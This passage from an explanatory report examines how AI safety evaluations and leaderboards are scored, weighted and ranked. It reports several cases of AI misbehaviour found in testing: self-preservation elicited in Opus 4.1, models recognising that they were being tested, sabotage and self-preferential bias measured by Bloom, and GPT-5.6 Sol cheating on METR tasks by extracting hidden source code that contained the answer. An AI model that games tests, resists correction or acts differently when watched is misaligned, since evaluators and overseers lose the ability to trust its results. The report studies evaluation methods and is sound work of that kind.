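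Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly all settings, and that alone could produce the two higher values of W. If one of four models always ranks last and the order of the other three is random, W averages about 0.7. The results therefore support the claim that Sonnet 4.5 was less biased than the other three, but they don't establish an order among those three.

Bloom appears to have no later version and no published check by outside researchers. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 ran and judged the tests, and Anthropic's models had the lowest rates overall. That doesn't prove favouritism, since Opus 4.1 gave itself a rate of 85% on self-preservation. But Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly showed signs of recognising that they were being tested, so the low rates of the three Claude models may not hold in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this problem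 to Petri, a companion tool for open-ended exploration.

### The software around the model

Companies often build a model into software that splits up tasks, calls tools or checks answers. Developers call this software a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models from early 2026 on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and appropriate refusal. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored outputs:

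- With ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools.
- With the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it.
- With map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

On average, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. But these averages combine effects in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The gap between the two models moved by 35.6 points in Llama 4's favour, enough to reverse a 30-point lead for Opus.

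Map-reduce also changed the questions. The sycophancy questions were multiple-choice, but the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the model worked on the parts as open-ended questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions in both formats. On sycophancy, the share of safe answers was 19.6 percentage points higher in the open-ended format. GPT-5.2 came first on the multiple-choice questions, while Opus 4.6 did on the open-ended ones. Some of the difference between formats may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model marked the others.

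Scoring errors can also look like differences between systems. In a side test of factual recall, two commercial-style frameworks first appeared to be 48 points apart. Gringras read the raw answers and found that the scoring program had counted the word "I" at the start of long answers as a choice of option I. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. More prompts would not have exposed the mistake, because one framework produced long answers far more often than the other.

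### What an interval from 0 to 0.88 allows

Gringras also estimated how well a model's average over the four benchmarks and four set-ups (direct use and the three scaffolds) would generalise to other benchmarks and scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient, G, measures this. It is a form of reliability:

G = V_model / (V_model + V_scaffold / 4 + V_benchmark / 4 + V_rest / 16)

V_model is the variance between models' averages over all possible benchmarks and scaffolds. V_scaffold and V_benchmark measure how much the differences between models change across scaffolds and benchmarks respectively, and V_rest is the remaining variation.

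G was 0.25, which means that a second composite built from four other benchmarks and four other set-ups would correlate with the first at about 0.25. The largest component was V_benchmark, the model-by-benchmark interaction, at 58.8% of the random variance. Testing more scaffolds would therefore barely raise G. The published figures imply that it would reach only about 0.28 with unlimited scaffolds and four benchmarks. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for eight set-ups and 12 benchmarks.

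The 95% interval for G is wide, from 0 to 0.88, because the analysis had complete results for only five models. The table shows what this range means for a company that picks the model with the higher composite score. Each entry is the chance that this model is also safer on average across all benchmarks and scaffolds. The calculations assume normal distributions and a standard deviation of about 5 points for composite scores, as implied by Gringras's figures.

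| Lead in the composite score | If G is 0 | If G is 0.25 | If G is 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 50% | 59% | 86% |
| 5 points | 50% | 65% | 97% |
| 10 points | 50% | 78% | over 99% |

The data are compatible with a 5-point lead being either meaningless or close to conclusive. Gringras therefore concludes that a single composite can't support a decision to release a model, but does not claim that composites are useless.

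Even the interval is rough, because Gringras calculated it by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the same five, with repeats allowed, so a typical draw contained only three or four different models. The estimate also depended on the data used. G was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0 with the records that Gringras later excluded. A method that could include the sixth model gave 0.37. Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, also built most of the evaluation software, so a replication with independently built software would be valuable.

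The company can still measure one behaviour in one scaffold. If it plans to use map-reduce and cares about sycophancy, it can test that combination directly and doesn't need a score that generalises beyond it.

### Risk attitudes under repetition and higher stakes

A model can give almost the same answer every time it is asked the same question and still behave differently when the situation changes. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measured both the variation between repeated answers and the variation between situations. Models chose between a gamble, with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which a model stops choosing the gamble. A model that compares average payoffs gambles when offered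 9 tokens and accepts 10, so its certainty equivalent is about 9.5. A lower figure means the model is more cautious.

The researchers gave the models each choice 50 times, then changed the wording and format. The table gives the standard deviation over repeated runs and the range of certainty equivalents across each kind of change, both in tokens.

| Model | Repeated runs | Rewording (most similar 80% of versions) | Order of the options | Choices shown together or separately |
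|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

Larger numbers mean less stability, so by these figures Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. The paper's text, however, describes it as the most stable.

The other models' near-perfect stability didn't extend to larger sums. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the experiment with dollar gambles whose average payoff ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million it accepted a sure amount about 8% below the gamble's average. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the discount grew from about 5% to 15%, and for Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutral. In a test with only $10 gambles, GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama 4 Maverick would have looked almost identical.

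The measured difference between two models can depend just as much on who benefits. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when it played for its own tokens and 7.76 when it played for a person's, while Opus 5's were 9.10 and 7.98. Kimi was clearly less cautious than Opus when playing for itself, but their results were too close to distinguish when they played for a person. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at about 9.5 in both cases.

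In realistic scenarios, most models were close to risk-neutral most of the time, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of them. In one, it preferred guaranteed permission to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over a gamble that averaged 45. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious only when investing a pension fund.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the average payoff, which stays the same however the question is worded. In support, they found that earlier OpenAI models came closer to neutral when the format made this calculation easier. If they are right, the stability comes from the task having a numerical answer and isn't evidence of a lasting attitude to risk. The variation in Opus 5's choices across scenarios makes it harder to predict from a simple test, but isn't necessarily a fault, since a pension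 fund may call for more caution than a game. All the gambles had even odds, and the researchers warn that such choices may not predict behaviour in more autonomous tasks.

### Five ways to ask about the same preference

The effect of format can be much larger when the question has no numerical answer. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. Each outcome appeared in five question formats, which Hung calls instruments. In one, the model was asked to choose between two outcomes, and in another, to predict such a choice. In two others, the model could collect points in return for an increasing penalty, described in numbers or in words, and Hung recorded when it stopped. In the fifth, the model was asked how much of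 one outcome it would trade for another. Hung repeated everything five times.

The result for each model is a profile that shows which outcomes it accepts more readily than others. Differences between the models' profiles that held across all instruments had a variance of 0.0279. Differences that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963. The share that depends on the instrument is therefore

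0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%

Noise alone would not produce such a high share. In 200 simulated studies without any instrument effect, it averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

With five instruments and five repeats, the generalizability coefficient for a profile was 0.35. With one instrument and one answer it was 0.05, and unlimited repeats of that instrument would raise it only to 0.12. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments, and these would also have to differ in kind. Choosing between outcomes and predicting that choice gave profiles that correlated at 0.99, so the second instrument added almost nothing. But the profiles from choosing and from the numerical version of the points game correlated at 0.01.

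Human oversight was an exception, with a coefficient of 0.89, so models differed in their attitude to oversight in much the same way whichever instrument Hung used. For four outcomes, including memory loss and the deletion of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), no difference between models held across instruments.

The main analysis covers only five of the eight models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too many answers that Hung couldn't score. Claude refused 18.4% of the requests. The remaining five had similar profiles, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, so there were few differences for any instrument to detect. More varied models might produce a higher coefficient, just as a judge looks better when it ranks very different systems. Hung also worked alone during a short research event and could not fully rule out a reversed scale in one instrument.

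### Self-description and behaviour

A questionnaire takes less work than generating and scoring hundreds of transcripts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves predict what they do. Each model completed a questionnaire 30 times, with 300 items about typical chatbot conduct, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. The answers grouped into five traits, and the scores were highly repeatable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs.

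Contreras then collected 100 answers to ordinary prompts from each model. Three judge models rated all 2,500 answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The first two columns of the table give correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Human and judge ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
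| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

Noise in the human ratings lowers the correlations in the first column, but it can't account for most of the gap. Even a perfect self-description could have reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Correcting for unreliable measurements raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 and leaves those for the other four traits between −0.18 and 0.26.

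The result is clearest for guardedness because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. The evidence that verbosity is an exception is weaker than it looks, because its uncorrected correlation has an interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and the models' descriptions of their own verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with how many words they wrote.

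Checking against judge models alone could have been misleading, because self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Contreras did not correct for testing several traits. Contreras also tested the same tendencies with short multiple-choice scenarios instead of direct statements. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

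### From one behaviour to another

A model's good result on one behaviour is weak evidence that it will do well on another. In the Bloom results, Kimi K2 Thinking had an elicitation rate of 2% for delusional sycophancy but between 42% and 74% for the other three behaviours. Opus 4.5's rate was 0% for delusional sycophancy and sabotage but 43% for self-preferential bias. The large model-by-benchmark interaction in Gringras's study supports the same conclusion. Sensitivity to scaffolds also differs between models. Within a benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2's share of safe answers varied by an average of 27.7 points across the four set-ups, while Gemini 3 Pro's varied by an average of 6.1 points on the three benchmarks with valid results.

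A 40-point gap between two chatbots is convincing evidence that they differ on the test the company ran. Before relying on that gap, the company should repeat the test in the scaffold it plans to use, because changing the scaffold moved the gap between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 by almost 40 points. If the gap is only 5 points, the company should also change the rollout model and the question format, and treat the chatbots as tied if their ranking changes. If it is worried about sabotage as well as sycophancy, it needs a separate test for sabotage.

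## How do weights, cut-offs and ranking rules change which model comes out ahead?

Once the company has separate results for sycophancy, sabotage and other behaviours, it has to combine them to choose a chatbot. Two reasonable rules for combining the same scores can put different chatbots first. More data won't settle this, because the results would still differ even if every score were exact.

### How much each class counts

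Two invented chatbots answer the same 1,000 prompts, which fall into three classes. The scores are shares of good answers.

| Class | Prompts | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 800 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Health worries | 100 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Money decisions | 100 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Average over prompts | | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Average over classes | | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Averaging over prompts gives everyday advice 80% of the weight, and averaging over classes gives it a third. If everyday advice has weight w, model A gains 0.05 × w on it and loses 0.15 × (1 − w) on the rest, so A comes out ahead when w is above 0.75.

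Weighting each class by its share of customers' conversations is enough only if all bad answers do equal harm. Otherwise, the company should multiply each share by the harm a bad answer in that class does. Suppose the 1,000 prompts match the customers' conversations, but a bad answer about health or money does twice as much harm as a bad everyday answer. The weights are then 800 for everyday advice, 200 for health and 200 for money. Everyday advice has 67% of the total weight, and B is the better choice.

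Noise affects the average over classes more than the average over prompts. If the chatbots' results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.3 points when averaged over classes and 1.6 points when averaged over prompts, because only 200 prompts determine two thirds of the class average. B's 8-point lead is still statistically significant, but A's 1-point lead is not.

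The ranking under equal weights also depends on where the evaluator draws the class boundaries. Splitting everyday advice into seven classes with the same scores would give it seven ninths (78%) of the weight and put A ahead. Duplicate tasks also add weight to whatever they test.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) recalculated the results of *HumanSightBench*, their benchmark of 2,876 questions about images, using different weights. The questions fall into seven categories, which are divided into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra led Qwen-3.8-Max by 1.7 points with questions weighted equally, by 4.8 with categories weighted equally and by 2.3 with abilities weighted equally. The ranking of the eight models was the same under all three weightings.

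A different mix of questions could have changed the order. Questions about reading text in images make up 46% of the test, and Qwen leads on them by 4.7 points. The published figures imply that Astra leads by about 7 points on everything else, so Qwen would come first if text questions made up more than about 60% of the test. A company that digitises documents might therefore prefer Qwen. Weighting each ability equally also has a drawback, because a question from a group of 10 would then count 48 times as much as one from the group of 484.

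### Where the cut-off falls

A cut-off on the scoring scale can also reverse the ranking of two models. On the ten-point scale for a harmful behaviour, chatbot A always scores 5. Chatbot B scores 2 in 80% of cases and 9 in the other 20%, for a mean of 3.4. B has the lower mean, but at the company's cut-off of 7, its elicitation rate is 20% and A's is zero.

| Cut-off | A's elicitation rate | B's elicitation rate |
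|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 to 5 | 100% | 20% |
| 6 to 9 | 0% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10, the mean score is the sum of the elicitation rates at all ten cut-offs. For A this is five times 100%, or 5, and for B it is 2 + 7 × 0.2, or 3.4. If one chatbot's rate is never higher than the other's at any cut-off, and is lower at some, its mean must be lower too. The company can therefore plot both rates against the cut-off. If the lines don't cross, no cut-off will put the chatbots in the opposite order from their means.

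If they cross, the company has to decide how harm grows with the score. A rise from 2 to 3 counts the same in the mean as a rise from 8 to 9. B would still do less harm on average if harm grew with the square of the score (19.4 compared with 25), but more if it grew with the cube (152 compared with 125). A cut-off of 7 is right for a company that can tolerate a 5 but must report or compensate for every 9.

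### Simpson's paradox

A third kind of reversal occurs when two models receive different prompts. For example, a company might use both chatbots and send most of the hard requests to A, which it considers more capable.

| Requests | A's good answers | B's good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Hard | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

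A is better at both easy and hard requests, but B has the higher total because most of its requests were easy. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The total weights each chatbot's scores by its own mix of requests, whereas the different weights in the first example reflected different priorities. If both chatbots are given the same weights, A comes out ahead whatever those weights are. With equal weights for easy and hard requests, it leads by 77.5% to 70%.

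The best protection is to give both models the same prompts. If that isn't possible, the company can calculate a rate for each class and apply the same weights to both models. This corrects only for the classes the company has identified. If A also receives the hardest of the hard requests, the adjusted comparison remains biased against it.

### Averages, worst cases and repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance p of success at a task, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k.

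In the next invented example, the tasks fall into two equally large classes. Chatbot A has a 60% chance of solving each task in either class. Chatbot B always solves every task in the first class. In the second, it always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Summary | A | B | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60% | 55% | Estimating how many single requests will succeed |
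| Worst class | 60% | 10% | Checking that no group of customers gets poor service |
| At least one success in three | 94% | 55% | Using the model where someone can test its attempts and keep a good one |
| Three successes in three | 22% | 55% | Letting the model repeat a job without supervision |

One harmful answer may be enough to do damage. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions on 1% of attempts, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting them. The mean describes a typical customer's experience but not what a persistent attacker can obtain, which depends on the chance of at least one harmful answer.

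A high average can also hide a weak class. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a headline rate of 88.9% for refusing or redirecting harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and kinds of harm. If there were ten equally weighted kinds of harm, a model could reach that average by scoring 88.9% on every kind, or by scoring 98.8% on nine and zero on the tenth.

A model's score on its worst class is noisy. If a chatbot's true rate is 80% in each of ten classes and a company tests 50 prompts per class, the lowest observed rate will average about 71%. Adding more small classes lowers it further, so two models need the same number of prompts in each class for a fair comparison. In *HumanSightBench*, Seed-Evolving trails Qwen by 5.5 points overall but beats it by 26.0% to 22.9% on counting, the worst ability for both, a difference of four questions out of 131.

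*HumanSightBench* counts a question as solved if at least one of three attempts is right, and Su and colleagues warn that this doesn't measure repeatable correctness. Astra scores 65.6% under this rule, but its average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 21.9%, if only one attempt was right on each solved question, to 65.6%, if all three were.

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports three summaries of the same runs. In each of its 36 tasks, a model tries to improve working software or machine-learning code over several hours. Each model tried every task three times. The last column shows how often a model beat its rivals, comparing mean scores on each task and counting a tie as half a win.

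| Model | Mean of three | Best of three | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Opus 4.6 ranks first under every rule. Kimi overtakes Gemini for second place when only the best run counts, but a difference of 0.01 on 36 tasks is no reason to prefer either. GPT-5.4 is well ahead of Grok on best runs but slightly behind it in the share of comparisons won.

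### One strength for every model

On a platform such as Chatbot Arena, models face different opponents, so a raw win rate can mislead in the same way as the total in Simpson's paradox. A model that mostly meets weak rivals will win more often. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, corrects for this by giving each model i a strength θ_i and assuming that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

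The evaluator then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model.

Under the formula, odds multiply. If A beats B in 60% of votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, A should beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If voters instead preferred C to A 60% of the time, and every pair had the same number of votes, all three would get the same strength and the leaderboard would not show the cycle.

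Giving each model a single strength also means that the gap between two models doesn't depend on the prompt. Suppose A beats B in 80% of votes on coding and 30% of votes on everything else. A wins most votes overall if coding makes up more than 40% of the prompts, so the ranking depends on who uses the platform.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found that model rankings differed greatly between types of prompt in 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI. The researchers sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared each category's ranking with the overall ranking. The Spearman correlation was above 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.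 MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

Some of this reshuffling must be noise, because an average category has about 70 decisive votes per model, which gives a win rate a standard error of around 6 points. Noise can't explain MiniMax-M1's 138 wins and 30 losses in mathematics. Those wins don't show that the model was the most accurate, though. It ranked fourth for correct answers, and when only one of two answers to a mathematical question was right, voters chose the right one 74% of the time.

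Some of the votes carry little information about any category. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of them. A question about how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times with small changes in wording. Those 205 votes are only 0.15% of the total, but leaderboard rankings can depend on far fewer votes.

### Removing two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Testing every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the models' strengths. Every reversal they report is therefore real, although the method can miss others.

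| Votes | Number removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena, people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| MT-Bench, judge model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were unexpected losses to low-ranked models, as The Decoder described. Removing them moved one version of GPT-4 above another. Such losses have a strong effect because, when the ranking model is fitted, each vote pulls an AI model's estimated strength up or down in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. The gap is 0.95 for a loss that was given a 5% chance, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

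The search looks for the worst case, and removing two random votes would almost never change the leader. But the result does show that the two versions were practically tied. In a simple contest between two models with 1,000 votes, a statistically significant lead is at least 62 votes, so removing two could not reverse it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert voters and carefully written questions. The scores of its top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may also have been further apart, since the study found that a ranking's sensitivity depends on the gap between scores. Ranks based on confidence intervals were also sensitive. In some cases, removing a few votes cost a model its sole hold on first place.

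### Tasks as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. Each task ranks the models, and a rule combines these rankings. Social choice theory studies such rules.

Jean-Charles de Borda's method gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each task. Many benchmarks rank models by mean win rate, which produces the same order. The Marquis de Condorcet compared candidates in pairs, and a Condorcet winner is a model that beats each rival on a majority of tasks.

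In an invented test with five tasks, chatbot A beats B on three and loses on two, so A wins by either method. B's developer then enters C, a slightly weaker copy of B.

| Tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | A | B | C |
| Two tasks | B | C | A |

By Borda's method, A has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2. B now wins, although the order of A and B is unchanged on every task. A is still the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals on three tasks. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier research showed that developers could exploit mean win rates in this way by submitting several near-copies of a model. The share of comparisons won in *AUTOLAB* has the same weakness.

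*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found such reversals in real data from HELM, an evaluation suite that records each model's accuracy, response time and answer length. On high-school world history, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth place, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's rank on response time but not GPT-3.5's. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of 57 subjects.

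Condorcet's method avoids this problem, but it can produce a cycle, just as a judge's choices between three answers can. On formal logic, three models ranked as follows on the three criteria, with shorter times and shorter answers counted as better.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
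| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

A majority ranking, which places one model above another if it wins on most criteria, can form a cycle. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of models and criteria and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles were much rarer in the sets they tested systematically, where the majority ranking was coherent in 94% of cases. It was coherent in every case with three measures of accuracy, and in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

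### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems. If there are at least three models and at least two criteria, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion puts A above B, so does the result.
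- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always decides the order.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B depends only on how each criterion orders those two.

Majority comparisons can violate social ordering, and Borda's method violates independence. Ranking by accuracy alone satisfies both but makes accuracy a dictator.

A combined ranking can still be meaningful despite the theorem, because real criteria don't produce every possible combination of rankings. One favourable pattern is single-peakedness, where the models can be arranged in a single line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, a large model might rank first on accuracy, a small one on response time and one in between on a third criterion. If the pattern holds and the number of criteria is odd, the majority ranking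 has no cycles and meets the theorem's other conditions. For 41% of the combinations of models and criteria they tested, Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in all 57 subjects.

### When numerical scores escape the theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, which don't record the size of a difference. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that the independence condition rules out using that information, so a lead of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 1,000. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5 therefore beat GPT-4 because it was 0.08 seconds faster and its answers were a fraction of a byte shorter, although it was far less accurate.

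The theorem need not apply to averages of numerical scores if a point means the same thing on every task. In the first example, all three classes are scored by the share of good answers, so a weighted average ranks all the chatbots and lets every class affect the result. It puts A above B whenever all three classes do, and it compares the two using only their own scores. Choosing the weights still requires judgement.

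The escape fails if the units have no common meaning. Nobody can average seconds and accuracy without deciding how much accuracy a second is worth. Evaluators often avoid this decision by rescaling each criterion so that the worst model tested gets 0 and the best gets 1, which makes the result depend on irrelevant models again. Suppose accuracy has 60% of the weight and speed has 40%:

| Chatbot | Accuracy | Words per second | Total for A and B only | Total after adding C |
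|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 60% | 80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | 20% | 65 | | 0.20 |

C is worse than B in both respects, but its poor accuracy widens the range of the scale and makes B's shortfall look small. *AUTOLAB* avoids this by scoring each task against a fixed starting program and a human-written solution, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores.

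Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that combine numerical scores and eleven that combine rankings. They found that the more the order of the models varied between tasks, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to changes that shouldn't matter. This makes sense, because if every task ranks the models in the same order, the tasks' weights hardly matter. A benchmark that covers many different behaviours gives more information but a less stable overall ranking.

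### How should METR have counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating?

The choice of scoring rule can affect a test result more than sampling noise does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It calls this the model's time horizon. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored the model's cheating. Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

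| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, and the highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The interval for the standard rule doesn't include the estimate for the second rule, because the interval reflects uncertainty from the sample of tasks and not from the choice of rule.

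How cheating is counted also determines how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Counting cheating as success would increase Sol's horizon about 24-fold.

Leaving out the disputed attempts changes the mix of tasks, as in Simpson's paradox, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If Sol mostly cheated on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, leaving out those attempts also makes it look more capable than it is. Counting them as failures could make it look less capable than it is, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks if it hadn't found a shortcut.

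The standard rule is the best of the three for estimating how much work Sol will complete without cheating. Its result still depends on METR detecting the cheating, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To judge Sol's capabilities, METR relied partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

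The company faces a smaller version of this problem whenever a chatbot refuses to answer or a judge can't score a transcript. It can count these cases as failures, count them as successes or leave them out, and a chatbot that refuses often will rank higher or lower depending on which it chooses.

### How to report a ranking that depends on the rule

The company should choose its weights, cut-off, treatment of refusals and main summary before it sees the results. Otherwise it may settle on whichever rule favours the chatbot it already prefers. If two chatbots are equally good and an evaluator tries five independent rules at the 5% level, at least one rule will show a significant difference 23% of the time. In practice the rules are applied to the same data, so they aren't independent and the risk is usually smaller, but it's still above 5%.

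It should then publish the class scores beside the total so that readers with other priorities can apply their own weights. Jung and colleagues built an interactive leaderboard for this, where users choose categories and adjust their importance. They tried it with only ten people, so there is little evidence that it leads to better choices. Users who adjust the weights while watching the ranking can also steer it towards a favourite, so it is safer to set the weights before seeing the ranking.

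Recalculating the result under other reasonable rules shows how much the conclusion depends on the main rule. For the first pair of chatbots, the most useful result to report is that A is better if everyday advice deserves more than 75% of the weight. When criteria have no common unit, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether the majority comparisons give a complete ranking. If they don't, one model may still beat every other. If none does, the evaluator can report the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests, 40 gave a complete ranking, another 21 had a clear winner and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shorter list of models.

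The evaluator should also show which positions in the ranking could change because of noise. Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions in HELM. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

A leaderboard can report a range of ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. If three chatbots score 82, 80 and 78 and a difference must exceed 3 points to be significant, their ranges are 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3. Sorting them into tiers would be harder, because the middle chatbot is tied with both of the others, but those two are not tied with each other. With 20 equally good models there are 190 pairs, and about 10 would differ significantly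 by chance at the 5% level, so a long leaderboard needs a stricter threshold.

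## Does a model have one fixed distribution of behaviour to measure?

The rules in the previous section combine rates the company has already measured. Collecting more outputs makes those rates more precise only if all the outputs come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities. That depends on what stays fixed while the company collects them.

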